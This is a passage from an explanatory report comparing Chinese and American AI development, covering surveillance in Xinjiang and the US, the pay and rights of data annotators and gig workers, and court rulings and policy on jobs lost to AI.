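*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), a review of dangers from AI, describes the cycle as self-sustaining, because governments that want control pay for better AI, which then makes control easier. Beraja and colleagues are more cautious, noting that the usual drawbacks of autocracy, such as the risk that the state will seize a successful company, could offset the cycle. Income from police and city contracts can also be unreliable. Cheng and Lim report that revenue at SenseTime, a leading facial-recognition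 company, fell by 10.6 percent in 2023 as smart-city work shrank and public customers left bills unpaid. SenseTime has since moved into generative AI.

Cheng and Lim doubt that access to police data explains the companies' gains and credit the demanding orders instead. One tender from Shanghai's Songjiang district, for example, was for servers that could process 96 video streams at once and recognise faces and vehicles with at least 99 percent accuracy.

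Some evidence also supports the data explanation. Companies with police contracts later made more software for storing and managing large amounts of data, which they would need if they had access to police files. They may also have built it for the police to use. In either case, contracts that make companies return or delete the data protect the people in the videos only from the companies, not from the police.

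### How the Xinjiang system works

The most intrusive surveillance system documented in China is in Xinjiang, a north-western region with about 13 million Uyghurs and other Turkic Muslims. Police there use the Integrated Joint Operations Platform, built by the state-owned military contractor CETC. For *China's Algorithms of Repression*, Human Rights Watch had a security company reverse engineer a 2017 copy of the phone app officials use to communicate with the platform. The investigators couldn't log in or examine the central system, so they know more about the instructions officials received through the app than about how the platform selected its targets.

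The platform collects data from street cameras, checkpoints, parcel deliveries and devices that detect nearby phones. When officials visit people's homes, they add details such as height, blood type and the colour of the family car. Human Rights Watch's *China Big Data Fuels Crackdown Minority Region* (2018) describes a form with questions about how many times a day a businessman prayed and which mosque he attended.

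The platform links this information to each person's identity number and checks for anything classed as abnormal. Many of its rules seem simple. For example, if someone drives a car registered to another person, the platform directs an officer to investigate. It also flags people who use more electricity than normal or leave their home area without police permission. The app lists 51 suspicious internet tools, including WhatsApp, and treats avoiding the front door as a warning sign.

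An officer then questions the person or their relatives, sometimes checks a phone, and reports whether the person seems suspicious. The consequences range from a ban on leaving the area to house arrest or detention in a "political education" camp. Human Rights Watch cites estimates that the camps held up to a million people.

A leaked list of more than 2,000 detainees from Aksu prefecture gives some of the reasons for their detention. Human Rights Watch's *China Big Data Program Targets Xinjiang's Muslims* (2020) describes a woman on the list who had received four calls from a foreign number. When researchers rang the number, her sister answered. Others were detained for studying the Quran without permission or repeatedly switching off their phones. Officials gave terrorism or extremism as the reason for about 10 percent of the detentions, but didn't accuse even these people of committing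 or planning violence.

Officials made the final decisions, often carelessly. One told Human Rights Watch in 2019 that arrest quotas had led them to detain drunkards and people who argued with their neighbours. Later, tired of the constant alerts, officials asked leading questions and filled in whatever answer would close the case. No court or prosecutor seems to have approved the detentions, although China's constitution requires one of them to approve an arrest.

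The Chinese government says the system targets criminals precisely and keeps Xinjiang safe. The region suffered deadly attacks, including the bombing of an Urumqi market in 2014, and officials say there have been none since the end of 2016. Mass detention may have prevented some attacks. But a system that detains someone over a sister's phone calls is not precise, and the list suggests most of the people it caught had done nothing violent.

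Most of this evidence dates from 2016 to 2020. The government announced in December 2019 that everyone in the camps had "graduated", a claim that outsiders have had little chance to check. In August 2022 the UN human rights office concluded that the detentions may amount to crimes against humanity. CETC has also built a system with the same name in Yinchuan, the capital of Ningxia, where many Hui Muslims live. It is unclear how the police there use it.

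### Language models in censorship, policing and courts

Older censorship software mostly looks for banned words, so people avoid it with puns and allusions. Language models can recognise what a post means. In March 2025 the news site TechCrunch described a leaked set of 133,000 examples for a model that flags sensitive posts in Chinese. The examples included complaints about rural poverty and about police officers who extort money from businesses. The leak doesn't show who built the system. If officials use it to delete such posts, they lose information that could help them deal with poverty and corruption.

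The Australian Strategic Policy Institute, a think tank that receives money from Australia's defence department, reported in December 2025 that Chinese authorities were using AI in policing, courts and prisons. It also described state-backed work on language models for Uyghur and Tibetan, which would make it easier to monitor what minorities write. Two months earlier, OpenAI had banned a user who asked ChatGPT to help plan a system for tracking the journeys of Uyghurs and other "high-risk" people. In February 2026, the company said the user of an account linked to Chinese law enforcement had asked ChatGPT to edit reports on a covert campaign against critics abroad.

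Courts in Shenzhen have used a language model since 2024 to help judges process cases and draft documents. A 2022 opinion from China's Supreme People's Court allows AI to assist judges but not to decide cases for them. The model could save time in a dispute over an unpaid bill. In a criminal case, however, a busy judge might accept a draft without checking it closely, and the defendant would find this hard to prove.

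The reports on language models are weaker evidence than the study of facial recognition. They show what officials have bought or asked for, but nobody has measured how many more people the police catch or how many more posts are deleted as a result.

### Who buys surveillance AI abroad

Chinese and American companies both export surveillance technology. In *Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI* (2025), Beraja, Kao and colleagues found 250 Chinese export deals and 215 American ones between 2008 and 2021. Autocracies and weak democracies averaged 2.2 deals each with Chinese companies and 0.8 with American ones, while strong democracies averaged 1.6 and 2.4. American companies mostly sold to richer countries, which tend to be democracies, and showed no particular preference for or against autocracies once the economists adjusted for such differences. Chinese companies favoured autocracies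 and weak democracies when selling surveillance AI, but not when selling other advanced technologies.

These governments were also more likely to buy from China in years of domestic unrest, and the purchases coincided with less fair elections and other signs of democratic decline. The technology may have helped leaders hold on to power, or leaders who were already tightening control may have bought it as one tool among many.

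The figures come largely from company announcements, so they miss secret deals. American companies might not have announced sales to embarrassing customers, but the contrast with China remained when Beraja and colleagues excluded American exports. American companies also do not always refuse such customers. Human Rights Watch reports that the US company Thermo Fisher Scientific supplied DNA sequencers to Xinjiang's police while the police were collecting samples from residents.

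### China's rules, crime and public support

Defenders of Chinese surveillance can point to rules that limit it. Since June 2025, organisations that use facial recognition have needed a specific purpose and a real need for it. They may not make it the only way to verify identity if another method would work, so an apartment block has to let residents in without a face scan. The rules ban the technology in hotel rooms, changing rooms and public toilets. Anyone who stores the facial data of at least 100,000 people must register with the authorities.

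These rules give useful protection against shops, landlords and employers, but they do much less to restrain the police, whose ministry helped write them. Cameras in public places must be necessary for public security and marked with clear signs, but the authorities largely decide what public security requires. The rules also exempt facial recognition used for research or for training algorithms.

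A second defence is that surveillance makes people safer. China reports fewer than one homicide a year per 100,000 people, compared with more than five in the United States in 2023. But Chinese police recorded about 28,000 homicide cases in 2000 and about 10,000 in 2014, so much of the fall came before facial recognition was common. China also has stricter gun laws than the United States. Eric Piza and colleagues reviewed 40 years of research on security cameras, mostly from Western countries, and found that crime fell by about 13 percent in places that installed them. The effect was strongest in car parks, and there was no significant effect on violent crime. Cameras probably prevent some theft in China too, but preventing theft doesn't require the state to monitor people's religious practice.

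Chinese people also express more support for facial recognition. In a 2019 online survey by Genia Kostka and colleagues, 67 percent of Chinese respondents accepted it, compared with 48 percent of Americans. Some Chinese respondents may have hidden their doubts, and others may not have known how the state uses it. China's social credit systems, which rate or blacklist people and companies, offer related evidence. When Xu Xu, Kostka and Xun Cao told Chinese students that the government could use these systems for repression, support for them fell. This suggests that some of the approval depends on the authorities keeping such information out of the news.

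### Surveillance for profit

American companies also track people for commercial reasons. When someone opens a free app, it may send the phone's advertising ID and location to dozens of companies that bid to show an advertisement. Losing bidders receive this information too, and some keep it. Data brokers, which collect and resell personal information, can then work out where the phone's owner sleeps, works and worships.

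In December 2024, the Federal Trade Commission accused the data broker Gravy Analytics of selling location data without proper consent. Gravy claimed to process more than 17 billion location signals a day from about a billion devices, and its subsidiary Venntel sold data to US government agencies. The settlement barred both companies from selling data about visits to sensitive places such as clinics and churches, with an exception for some national security and law enforcement uses.

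Buying data helps agencies avoid a constitutional protection. The Supreme Court ruled in 2018 that police generally need a warrant to get someone's location history from a phone company. Agencies have argued that they don't need one for data sold on the open market. The House of Representatives passed a bill to close this gap in April 2024, but the Senate never voted on it. In 2020 the magazine Vice reported that a broker supplying US military contractors had obtained location data from Muslim Pro, a popular prayer app. From data the app had collected for commercial reasons, a broker could infer which mosque someone attended, which officials in Xinjiang had to ask people directly.

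Companies also sell the government AI for identifying and tracking people. Clearview AI copied billions of photographs from websites without asking the people in them, and it sells a search engine for faces to police and to Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE). In April 2025 ICE gave the software company Palantir a contract worth about $30 million for a system to help choose and track people for deportation. ICE officers also use a phone app called Mobile Fortify to scan faces in the street. According to an internal document published by 404 Media, people cannot refuse the scan, and the government keeps the photographs for 15 years, even those of American citizens.

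Profit-driven development doesn't keep surveillance out of the state's hands, because companies gather data that advertisers will pay for, and the government buys it too. A private company can, however, refuse to assist with surveillance. In February 2026 Anthropic would not drop contract terms that barred the Defense Department from using its models for mass surveillance of Americans. The Trump administration ordered federal agencies to stop using the company's products, and OpenAI quickly signed its own agreement with the department. A single company's refusal may achieve little if a competitor wants the contract.

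Public pressure can do more. Several cities, including Evanston in Illinois, ended their contracts with Flock Safety, which operates a national network of licence-plate cameras, after reports that local police had searched the network on behalf of immigration agents. Residents of Xinjiang had no such way to get the platform cancelled.

### What a wrongly flagged person can do

In January 2020 Detroit police arrested Robert Williams in front of his family after facial recognition wrongly matched his driving-licence photograph to video of a shoplifter. They held him for about 30 hours. Williams sued, and in 2024 the city paid him $300,000 and agreed that its police would no longer arrest anyone based on a facial-recognition match alone.

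Chinese courts have also helped individuals, mostly against companies. Guo Bing, a law lecturer, sued a wildlife park in Hangzhou that had begun to require face scans from season-ticket holders. In 2020 and 2021, the courts ordered the park to delete his data and pay him about 1,000 yuan. China's 2021 data protection law also covers government bodies, and other laws let people sue the police or claim compensation for wrongful detention. But the courts answer to the Communist Party, and the cases of the people on the Aksu List never reached a court.

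| Who wrongly flags the person | Remedies in China | Remedies in the United States |
|---|---|---|
| A company | A complaint to regulators or a lawsuit under the data protection law | Lawsuits under some state laws; weak federal privacy protection |
| Local police | Official review, a lawsuit or state compensation, but from courts under Party control | A judge can free the person, who can also sue for damages; officers often have immunity |
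| A security or immigration agency | In the Xinjiang camps, no access to a lawyer or a trial | A challenge to the detention in court; damages are hard to win, and deportation may come first |

In the United States, legal remedies depend heavily on where people live. Illinois lets people sue companies that collect their facial data without consent, but most states don't. Even in Illinois, victims' compensation may depend on how much surveillance the company sells. Clearview couldn't afford a large cash payment, so in March 2025 a federal judge approved a settlement that gives the people in its photographs a 23 percent stake in the company.

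People have less protection in immigration cases. Some non-citizens can be deported without a hearing before a judge, and the Supreme Court has made it very hard to sue individual federal officers for violating constitutional rights. In October 2025 Bennie Thompson, the senior Democrat on the House Homeland Security Committee, said ICE had told his staff that a Mobile Fortify match could outweigh a birth certificate as evidence of someone's status.

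A remedy also helps only those who know what happened to them. By January 2025, The Washington Post had identified at least eight Americans whom police wrongly arrested after a facial-recognition match. The true number is probably higher, because police often don't tell defendants that they used the technology. In Xinjiang, the outside world learned why people on the Aksu List were detained only because someone leaked a spreadsheet.

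## Labour conditions under both models

Supporters of state direction such as Cambron and Lo also say it treats workers better. Chinese law does protect employees replaced by AI better than American law does. But the annotators who prepare the data AI learns from earn little in both countries' supply chains. China has written many rules to protect delivery workers managed by algorithms, but it doesn't let them form an independent union to enforce those rules.

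### Students who label data to graduate

A data annotator may spend all day drawing boxes around pedestrians in street videos so that a driverless car can recognise them. In China, many annotators are vocational students. *China's AI boom depends on an army of exploited student interns* (Zhou and Chen, 2023), an investigation for the news site Rest of World, describes a computer science student in Shandong who interned at an annotation centre in 2021. She worked eight hours a day for four months and earned just over 1,000 yuan ($137) a month, about 80 percent of the local minimum wage. Her school required everyone in the class to complete the internship in order to graduate.

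Managers told the reporters that companies use interns because interns cost less and companies don't have to pay their social security. Some schools profit as well. At one company, students earned 3,000 to 4,000 yuan a month and their schools kept 600 to 1,000 of it.

In January 2022 China's education ministry published rules against most of this. Companies must pay interns at least the minimum wage, schools may not take commissions, and students may not do "simple, repetitive work". Two months later Baidu opened an annotation centre with a vocational school in Jiuquan, in the poor province of Gansu, and received 30 million yuan from the city government. A student complained on the mayor's online message board that the school was forcing more than 160 students to label data for Baidu or lose their degrees. Baidu told the reporters it was not aware of this.

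Nobody has counted how many schools broke the rules. One business owner guessed that students made up 20 to 30 percent of the country's annotators, but the reporters could not check that figure.

The central government had forbidden underpaying students. The companies wanted cheap labour, as companies elsewhere do, but they could recruit it easily because schools can withhold diplomas and local officials pay to attract investors. American contractors have no comparable power over their annotators, who can at least quit.

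### Annotation as poverty relief

Officials also promoted annotation as a way out of rural poverty. Initium Media's *教會機器認識蘋果之後，縣城「寶媽」被 AI 拋棄* (2026) describes centres that technology companies, charitable foundations and local governments began opening in poor inland counties around 2019. By the end of 2023 there were 17 centres, and about 5,800 people had worked in them, nearly 70 percent of them women. The centres gave mothers who couldn't leave their families to work in a distant city a rare chance of an office job with free weekends.

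Sixth Tone's *Behind China's AI Boom Are Computer Rooms Full of Rural Workers* likewise calls labelling a poverty-alleviation tool. But these jobs reached few people in an industry that Zhou and Chen say employs hundreds of thousands, and they didn't last. As AI improved, companies needed different kinds of data, and the work moved away from the county towns where mothers had been doing it.

The central government still encourages central and western regions to take on annotation work in new employment guidelines published in October 2026. Unless the new work requires more skill than drawing boxes, those regions may be competing for jobs that software is about to take over.

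### Fieldwork in 11 Chinese workplaces

The most direct comparison of the two countries' annotation industries is Wu, Muldoon and Xia's *Global data empires* (2025). Between July 2019 and January 2024, they studied 11 Chinese workplaces, spending 8 to 70 days at each. They interviewed 192 people, including 102 annotators and supervisors and 18 officials or staff of national AI institutions. For American companies they relied on other scholars' research, so their evidence on China is much stronger.

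Researchers have found that American companies usually buy data annotation from contractors in low-wage countries, and that the US government leaves the arrangements to them. Federal subsidies for chip factories come with wage standards, but these don't extend to annotators at home or abroad. Chinese companies mostly send the work to poor inland provinces, a practice the researchers call inland-sourcing. Chinese rules make it hard to send data abroad, and companies also want to keep it secret, because a competitor who saw what they were labelling could guess what they planned to build.

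In the Chinese system, large technology companies run labelling bases in partnership with local governments, which may charge no rent for at least three years. A base typically has 50 to 100 workers. At one in Guizhou, the government asked the company to give priority to disadvantaged women, including divorcees and people with little schooling. Basic pay was 1,500 yuan ($209) a month plus a bonus for each piece of work. Wu and colleagues name the local partner as the employer in one place and the technology company in another, which leaves it unclear who would be responsible for unpaid wages.

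Larger "labelling factories", with 500 to 1,000 workers, serve several companies at once. One of them used only vocational interns. Another had enough bargaining power to make a client pay monthly salaries, so its staff didn't have to redo rejected work without pay.

Small brokers pass some annotation work down a chain of middlemen to wherever labour is cheapest. Poor cities compete for it with subsidies, lower wages and looser labour rules. A manager remembered annotators earning more than 10,000 yuan a month in 2015 and 2016, but researchers found monthly pay of 1,500 to 3,000 yuan at one subcontractor. Wages had fallen at every type of workplace they visited, partly because software had taken over harder tasks, so brokers no longer needed such capable workers.

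State direction therefore decided where much of the work went, but it didn't keep wages up, and competition between local governments probably helped push them down. The policy did give poor Chinese regions some jobs that an American company would have sent abroad. Whether this served the public depends partly on which public we mean, since a job in Guizhou is one that a poorer country didn't get. (China's safety standard for annotation mainly concerns what is in the data, and it did not raise anyone's pay.)

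### Contractors in Kenya and the Philippines

In January 2023 Time magazine reported that Sama, a contractor for OpenAI, had paid Kenyans between $1.32 and $2 an hour after tax to label descriptions of child abuse, murder and torture. OpenAI needed the labels for a filter that would protect ChatGPT's users from such material. It paid Sama $12.50 an hour for the work, which Sama said also had to cover its other costs.

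The Washington Post reported in August 2023 that Remotasks, an online platform run by the San Francisco company Scale AI, often delayed, reduced or withheld payments to annotators in the Philippines. In March 2024 Remotasks abruptly stopped offering work in Kenya.

Wu and colleagues found that Chinese companies seldom sent annotation abroad, but their fieldwork ended in January 2024. In late 2025 Rest of World reported that middlemen were recruiting Kenyan students and graduates through WhatsApp groups to label videos for Chinese AI companies. The recruits earned about $5 a day, often without a contract. Beijing's rules on poverty relief and student internships do not protect these workers.

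| Annotators | Reported pay | Roughly per hour |
|---|---|---|
| Student intern in Shandong, 2021 (Zhou and Chen) | $137 a month | $0.80 |
| Interns at another Chinese company, 2023 (Zhou and Chen) | $409 to $545 a month for six-day weeks, less the school's cut | $1.60 to $2.00 |
| Workers at Chinese labelling bases (Wu and colleagues) | $209 a month plus bonuses | $1.20 before bonuses |
| Kenyans labelling text for OpenAI, 2021–22 (Time) | Hourly wage | $1.32 to $2.00 after tax |

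The first and third hourly figures assume 22 eight-hour days a month. A dollar also buys different amounts in Nairobi and rural Guizhou, so small differences in pay mean little. But the ranges overlap, which suggests that low pay has a cause common to both models. Many people can do basic annotation, most of them have few other job options, and the buyer can move the work to another town or country.

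Workers' ability to challenge their employers differs more between the two models than their pay does. In May 2023 more than 150 people who had moderated content or labelled data for contractors of Facebook, TikTok and OpenAI met in Nairobi and voted to form a union. In September 2024 Kenya's Court of Appeal allowed moderators whom Sama had dismissed to sue Meta, Facebook's owner, in Kenya. The workers owe these opportunities to Kenyan law, and the American government and companies deserve little credit for them.

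European law may help too. *Auditing African Content Moderators' Working Conditions* (2026) used the EU's data protection law to request the records that employers held on moderators. Two Sama workers received copies of their CVs, work permits and some of their payslips. Payslips can help prove underpayment, but the worker still has to find a court that will order the company to pay.

Annotators inside the United States earn far more, but they can also face problems when they complain. In 2025 the contractor GlobalLogic dismissed more than 200 people who evaluated answers from Google's AI, during a dispute over pay and conditions. Two of them complained to the National Labor Relations Board, the federal agency that protects workers' right to organise. The board couldn't decide cases for most of that year because it had too few members after President Trump dismissed one.

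### Delivery riders in China

Food-delivery platforms use algorithms to assign orders to riders and set a deadline for each one. In September 2020 the Chinese magazine Renwu reported that the longest time allowed for a three-kilometre delivery had fallen from an hour in 2016 to 38 minutes in 2018. Riders who went through red lights to avoid fines for lateness contributed to the shorter deadlines, because the algorithm recorded their faster trips and gave later riders less time.

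The report caused public outrage. In response, seven government bodies told platforms in July 2021 to stop basing deadlines on the strictest result their algorithms produced and to make sure riders earned at least the local minimum wage. The 2022 rules on recommendation algorithms required platforms to protect workers' pay and rest when software assigns orders. That year the government also began piloting work injury insurance, for which platforms pay a small premium on each order.

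Many riders need such a scheme because they are not legally anyone's employees. Platforms hire them through subcontractors or let them sign up for individual shifts. Zhicheng, a legal aid centre in Beijing, reported in 2021 that some subcontractors had riders register as one-person businesses, so that an injured rider had no employer to claim from. American platforms similarly avoid employers' duties by treating drivers as independent contractors.

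Some of the Chinese rules have had an effect, though slowly. In 2025 Meituan, the largest delivery platform, began replacing fines for lateness with a points system and logging riders out after 12 hours. It also promised to contribute to social insurance for some riders. But the retailer JD.com had just entered the food-delivery market and offered its full-time riders social insurance, so Meituan may have been responding to a competitor as well as to the government.

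Human Rights Watch reports that in April 2026 the Chinese government pledged to improve gig workers' social security, pay and rest. In the same document, the government told them to "follow the Party" and called for Party organisations to achieve "comprehensive coverage" of the gig economy. On June 12 China voted for an International Labour Organization convention on platform work, which it still had to ratify. A think tank affiliated with the Chinese government estimates that 320 million people in China depend on flexible, task-based work.

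Human Rights Watch objects that these commitments mean little if workers can't organise to enforce them. All legal unions in China belong to one federation controlled by the Communist Party, and people who organise outside it can go to prison. Beijing police detained Chen Guojiang, a delivery rider, in February 2021, and he spent almost a year in custody. He had run chat groups in which thousands of couriers helped one another with accidents and unpaid wages.

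The objection is strong because riders usually know before any inspector does that a deadline is impossible. Without a union, they depend on officials or journalists to notice the problem. They still protest, and Human Rights Watch describes one demonstration that followed a viral picture of a rider kneeling before a security guard, begging to be let through in time to meet a deadline. This fits the earlier evidence that Chinese officials respond to public pressure, but riders don't get that help when their humiliation isn't publicized.

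Companies competing for customers set the deadlines, and the state has tried to relax them. The party-state bans independent unions as a policy of its own, and state direction doesn't require such a ban. South Korea has both a national AI programme and powerful independent unions.

### Gig workers in the United States

American gig workers can form associations and protest without going to prison. But the federal law that requires employers to bargain with unions doesn't cover independent contractors, so a platform can refuse to negotiate. If drivers agree among themselves to demand higher fares, they may also break antitrust law.

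In 2020 Uber, Lyft, DoorDash and other platforms spent about $200 million on Proposition 22, a California ballot measure that lets them keep treating drivers as contractors in return for limited benefits. Voters approved it. In a survey of 127 platform workers in Texas, published in 2025, Human Rights Watch found median pay of $5.12 an hour after expenses, including tips. The federal minimum wage, which doesn't apply to contractors, is $7.25. The sample was small and not random, but similar workers would have the same legal position in most states.

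Some states and cities have gone further. New York City set a minimum wage for app-based delivery workers in 2023 and had raised it to $21.44 an hour by April 2025. In 2024 Massachusetts voters gave ride-hailing drivers the right to form unions and bargain collectively, and California's legislature did the same in 2025. Governments have also enforced older rules. In 2023 Uber and Lyft agreed to pay $328 million after New York's attorney general accused them of keeping money that belonged to drivers.

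A rider in New York City is better protected than most riders in China, while a driver in Texas has less protection on paper than one in Shanghai. No one seems to have compared what riders in the two countries earn after expenses, how often they are injured, or how often they receive compensation.

### Chinese rulings on dismissals

Chinese employees, unlike gig workers, can now use the courts when a company replaces them with AI. In the best-known case, a quality supervisor identified only as Zhou checked the answers of large language models at a technology company in Hangzhou. Pak (2026), in *A tech worker in China is laid off and replaced by AI*, reports that when AI took over this work, the company offered him a lower position with 40 percent less pay and dismissed him when he refused.

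The company offered 311,695 yuan (about $45,600) in compensation, according to the Hangzhou government's *Chinese court defends labor rights in new AI-replacement case* (2026). Zhou asked an arbitration panel for more and won. The company sued in a district court in August 2025 and lost, then appealed to the Hangzhou Intermediate People's Court and lost again.

The case depended on the meaning of "objective circumstances" in China's Labour Contract Law, which lets an employer dismiss someone if a major change in those circumstances makes the contract impossible to carry out and the two sides can't agree on a new one. According to Caixin's *Chinese Courts Rule Companies Cannot Fire Workers Simply to Replace Them* (2026), guidelines in Beijing reserve the phrase for events a company can't foresee or control, such as a natural disaster. The Hangzhou court held that adopting AI is a business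 strategy, so the company has to bear the cost. It also found it unreasonable to offer the worker a job at 15,000 yuan a month, down from 25,000.

Arbitrators in Beijing had reasoned the same way about a man named Liu, who had entered map data by hand since 2009. His employer began collecting the data with AI in early 2024 and dismissed him at the end of that year. The employer lost the arbitration and then went to court, according to the law firm Taylor Wessing (2026). In June 2026 a court in Guangzhou published a third case, about a graphic designer named Wei, whose employer had paid him 41,000 yuan in severance and had to pay another 35,000. Michigan Public's *China's courts side with workers displaced by AI, but job anxiety persists* (2026) quotes the judge as writing that "employers cannot shift the risks associated with normal technological updates onto employees."

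These rulings make dismissal more expensive without preventing it. A lawful dismissal of this kind costs an employer one month's pay for each year of service, and an unlawful one usually costs twice as much. An employee who earns 10,000 yuan a month and has worked for six years would receive 60,000 yuan if the dismissal were lawful and 120,000 if it were not. If AI does the job for 2,000 yuan a month, the company saves 8,000 a month and recovers the extra 60,000 in seven and a half months, so many companies would still go ahead. Employees can ask for their job back instead of money, but a court is unlikely to order this if the job no longer exists.

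The reports differ on whether employers must also retrain or reassign people before dismissing them. Bloomberg's *AI Sparks Alarm in China With Call to Protect Worker Rights* (2026) says courts have required this, while Caixin reports that the Hangzhou court only suggested it. Chinese court decisions don't bind other courts as precedents, although published "typical cases" influence judges.

Courts and ministries also choose which cases to publicise, so three victories don't show how often workers win. Hangzhou published Zhou's case on April 28, just before International Workers' Day. The Next Web interprets the rulings as being about social order as much as contracts, since urban youth unemployment was 15.3 percent in March. The employees got their money whatever the motive, but if that interpretation is right, the courts could become less generous when officials worry less about unrest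 or more about companies' profits. Gig workers gain nothing from these rulings because they have no employment contract for a company to break.

### The October 2026 guidelines

On October 23, 2026, China's State Council published guidelines on AI and employment. According to Lawfare, the government's AI Plus plan of August 2025 had already called for stronger assessments of the risk to jobs, and in January 2026 the labour ministry promised a dedicated policy. A wider jobs plan followed in June. Caixin's *China's New Jobs Plan Zeros In on AI, Youth Employment* (2026) reports that this plan told officials to consider jobs when they approve investments, and to extend work-injury insurance to 40 million more people by 2030.

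Xinhua's *China issues guidelines to promote employment amid AI advances* (2026) lists 18 tasks in the October document, from training programmes to early warnings of job losses. Yicai Global's *China Issues Guidelines to Mitigate AI's Impact on Jobs* (2026) highlights the most unusual task, which is that officials should introduce AI first in dangerous work and in sectors short of labour, and carefully manage its scope and pace in labour-intensive industries. In effect, the state may slow down a profitable use of AI to protect jobs, and the United States has no comparable policy.

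The full text, which 第一财经 published, is weaker on details and sets no penalties of its own. It "encourages" but doesn't require companies to explore a buffer period in which they give affected workers advance notice and help them find other work. Officials must assess the risk to jobs when they review certain AI projects that need approval and could cause large job losses. For other projects they should do so as local conditions allow. The text also promises to punish illegal discrimination and invasions of privacy by hiring algorithms, and to expand the four-year-old injury insurance pilot for gig workers.

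Local officials will also receive conflicting instructions. A factory can help meet the AI Plus plan's targets by replacing people, and an official who is judged by those targets may not want to stop it. Bloomberg cites reports that the government has been warning employers, particularly technology companies, against cutting jobs as they adopt AI. These private warnings could have more effect than the guidelines if companies follow them, but outsiders can't check whether they do. The guidelines are only weeks old, so there are no results to judge yet.

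Protecting existing jobs can hurt people without one. A company that expects trouble when it dismisses someone may hire fewer people, and young people in China already struggle to find work. Slower automation also means higher prices for the industry's products. The protection may be worth these drawbacks, but the government should count them when it assesses a project.

### AI layoffs in the United States

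Most American employees work "at will", which means a company can dismiss them for almost any reason, including to replace them with cheaper AI. Zhou would probably have had no case in an American court.

| An employee whose job AI takes over | China | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Dismissal because AI is cheaper | Unlawful in the published rulings | Usually lawful |
| Notice | 30 days or an extra month's pay, if the dismissal is lawful | 60 days for large layoffs at companies with at least 100 employees |
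| Severance | One month's pay per year of service, usually double if unlawful | None under federal law |
| Right to form an independent union | No | Yes |

Unions can win protections that the law doesn't provide. In 2023 Hollywood screenwriters went on strike for 148 days and won a contract that limits how studios use AI. An American dockworkers' union won limits on port automation in a contract that took effect in 2024. But only about one in ten American workers belongs to a union, and most of the jobs that AI now threatens are in non-union offices.

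US federal policy consists mostly of promises. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 offered money for retraining and a research centre to study AI's effect on jobs. A bill two senators introduced that November would require companies to report layoffs caused by AI. New York State added a question about automation to its layoff notices in 2025, which may produce useful information but doesn't protect jobs.

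The best-known estimate of job losses from AI comes from Goldman Sachs, whose economists counted 208,000 layoffs that companies attributed to AI between May 2023 and October 2026 (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Goldman crunches the layoff math*). That is about 5,000 a month, compared with roughly 1.7 million layoffs and dismissals nationwide in a typical month.

The count includes only announced layoffs that companies attributed to AI. It leaves out people who were never hired and teams that shrank as members left. It may also include ordinary cost-cutting, since blaming AI can make a chief executive sound forward-looking to investors. In June, Goldman used its own model to estimate a net loss of about 11,000 jobs a month in the industries AI affects.

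Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a firm that tracks layoffs, found that employers cited AI for a record 38,579 planned job cuts in May 2026, about 40 percent of that month's total. By October the number had fallen to 1,265, the lowest of the year. AI kept improving in those months, so either companies had finished a round of cuts or they had become less willing to give AI as the reason.

AI has also created jobs. Goldman estimates that employment in construction linked to data centres has risen 319,000 above its normal trend since 2022. But a laid-off graphic designer can't easily become an electrician, and the construction jobs end when the data centre opens. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Goldman says AI layoffs are starting to leave a 'long-lasting' scar* that displaced workers aged 35 and over have been hit hardest.

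In both China and the United States, companies replace people mainly to save money, much as the *Jacobin* critics of nationalisation would expect. China's government encourages this through its adoption targets but also makes it more expensive for companies. Testing Lo's claim that Chinese employers behave more responsibly would require a count of Chinese layoffs to compare with Goldman's, and no such count seems to exist. One would also be hard to produce now, because a Chinese company that says AI replaced its staff may have to pay double compensation, while an American company loses nothing in court by saying so.

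## Why the two models are hard to compare

Nobody knows whether AI has eliminated more jobs in China or in the United States, partly because Chinese companies have a legal reason to hide dismissals caused by AI. Even perfect figures wouldn't show that state direction caused any difference, because the two countries differ in many other ways and their AI industries depend on each other. People also disagree about how much liberty they would give up for wider access to AI.

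### Two countries with many differences

To measure the effect of state direction, researchers would need to compare China with a country that had the same history, income and government but left AI to investors. The United States is a poor substitute because its output per person was about $85,800 in 2024, against about $13,300 in China, and income affects how people use AI whoever directs its development. Pew Research Center (2025) found that people in richer countries had generally heard more about AI, and Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* notes that use of AI also rises with income.

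American AI developers have more money and more chips than Chinese ones. Bamboo Works' *China’s AI advances mask widening gap in private capital investment* puts private AI investment in 2025 at $285.9 billion in the United States and $12.4 billion in China. Those figures leave out government funds, so they understate what a state-directed industry can spend. In Hoover Institution's *America and China*, the writer Dan Wang estimates that the United States has roughly seven times as much computing capacity as China. American export controls account for part of this gap, and they would have hurt Chinese companies under either model.

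China also started later on chatbots. A late start leaves companies behind, but it lets them copy published methods without paying for all the failed experiments that came first. This may partly explain the low price of Chinese models.

Suppose Chinese users rate their AI services 10 points higher than American users rate theirs. State direction may have added all 10 points, or it may have taken away 5 while rapid economic growth added 15. Comparing only these two countries can't show which explanation is right. Adding South Korea or Switzerland helps a little, but each also differs in other ways that could affect the ratings.

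The dispute over chip controls shows how hard it is to judge a policy when we can't observe what would have happened without it. Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* says that the gap between the best American and Chinese models shrank from 12–14 months to about two or three while Washington was tightening the controls. It presents this as evidence against trying to hold China back by denying it chips. But without the controls, Chinese companies might have caught up completely. The size of the gap is also disputed, as Wang put it at six to nine months in November 2026.

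Both sides blame or credit the development model for things that predate it. Chinese censors were blocking websites long before the government had a plan for AI, and they would probably censor chatbots even if investors decided which products to build. American employers could already dismiss people at will in the nineteenth century, and Congress could change that law without making AI companies any less profit-driven.

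The two industries also make different things. RAND's *AI Development in the United States and China* (2026), a study of 1,181 companies, found American developers more concentrated in software, healthcare, scientific research and cybersecurity, and Chinese developers in robotics, driverless vehicles, manufacturing, transport and energy. A comparison of accidents would therefore include more Chinese robots and vehicles, and a comparison of bad medical advice would include more American health products. RAND calls the field "data-poor" and warns that in either country, official plans may not match what companies do.

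### Two industries that depend on each other

Neither the American nor the Chinese AI industry would look the same without the other, though most comparisons treat the two countries as separate experiments. In 2017, Google researchers published the transformer, the design behind today's language models, and Chinese companies build on it too. Transformers also use the residual network, a way of training very deep networks that a team at Microsoft's laboratory in Beijing published in 2015. Both industries now rely on that idea, which came from researchers in China working for a profit-driven American company.

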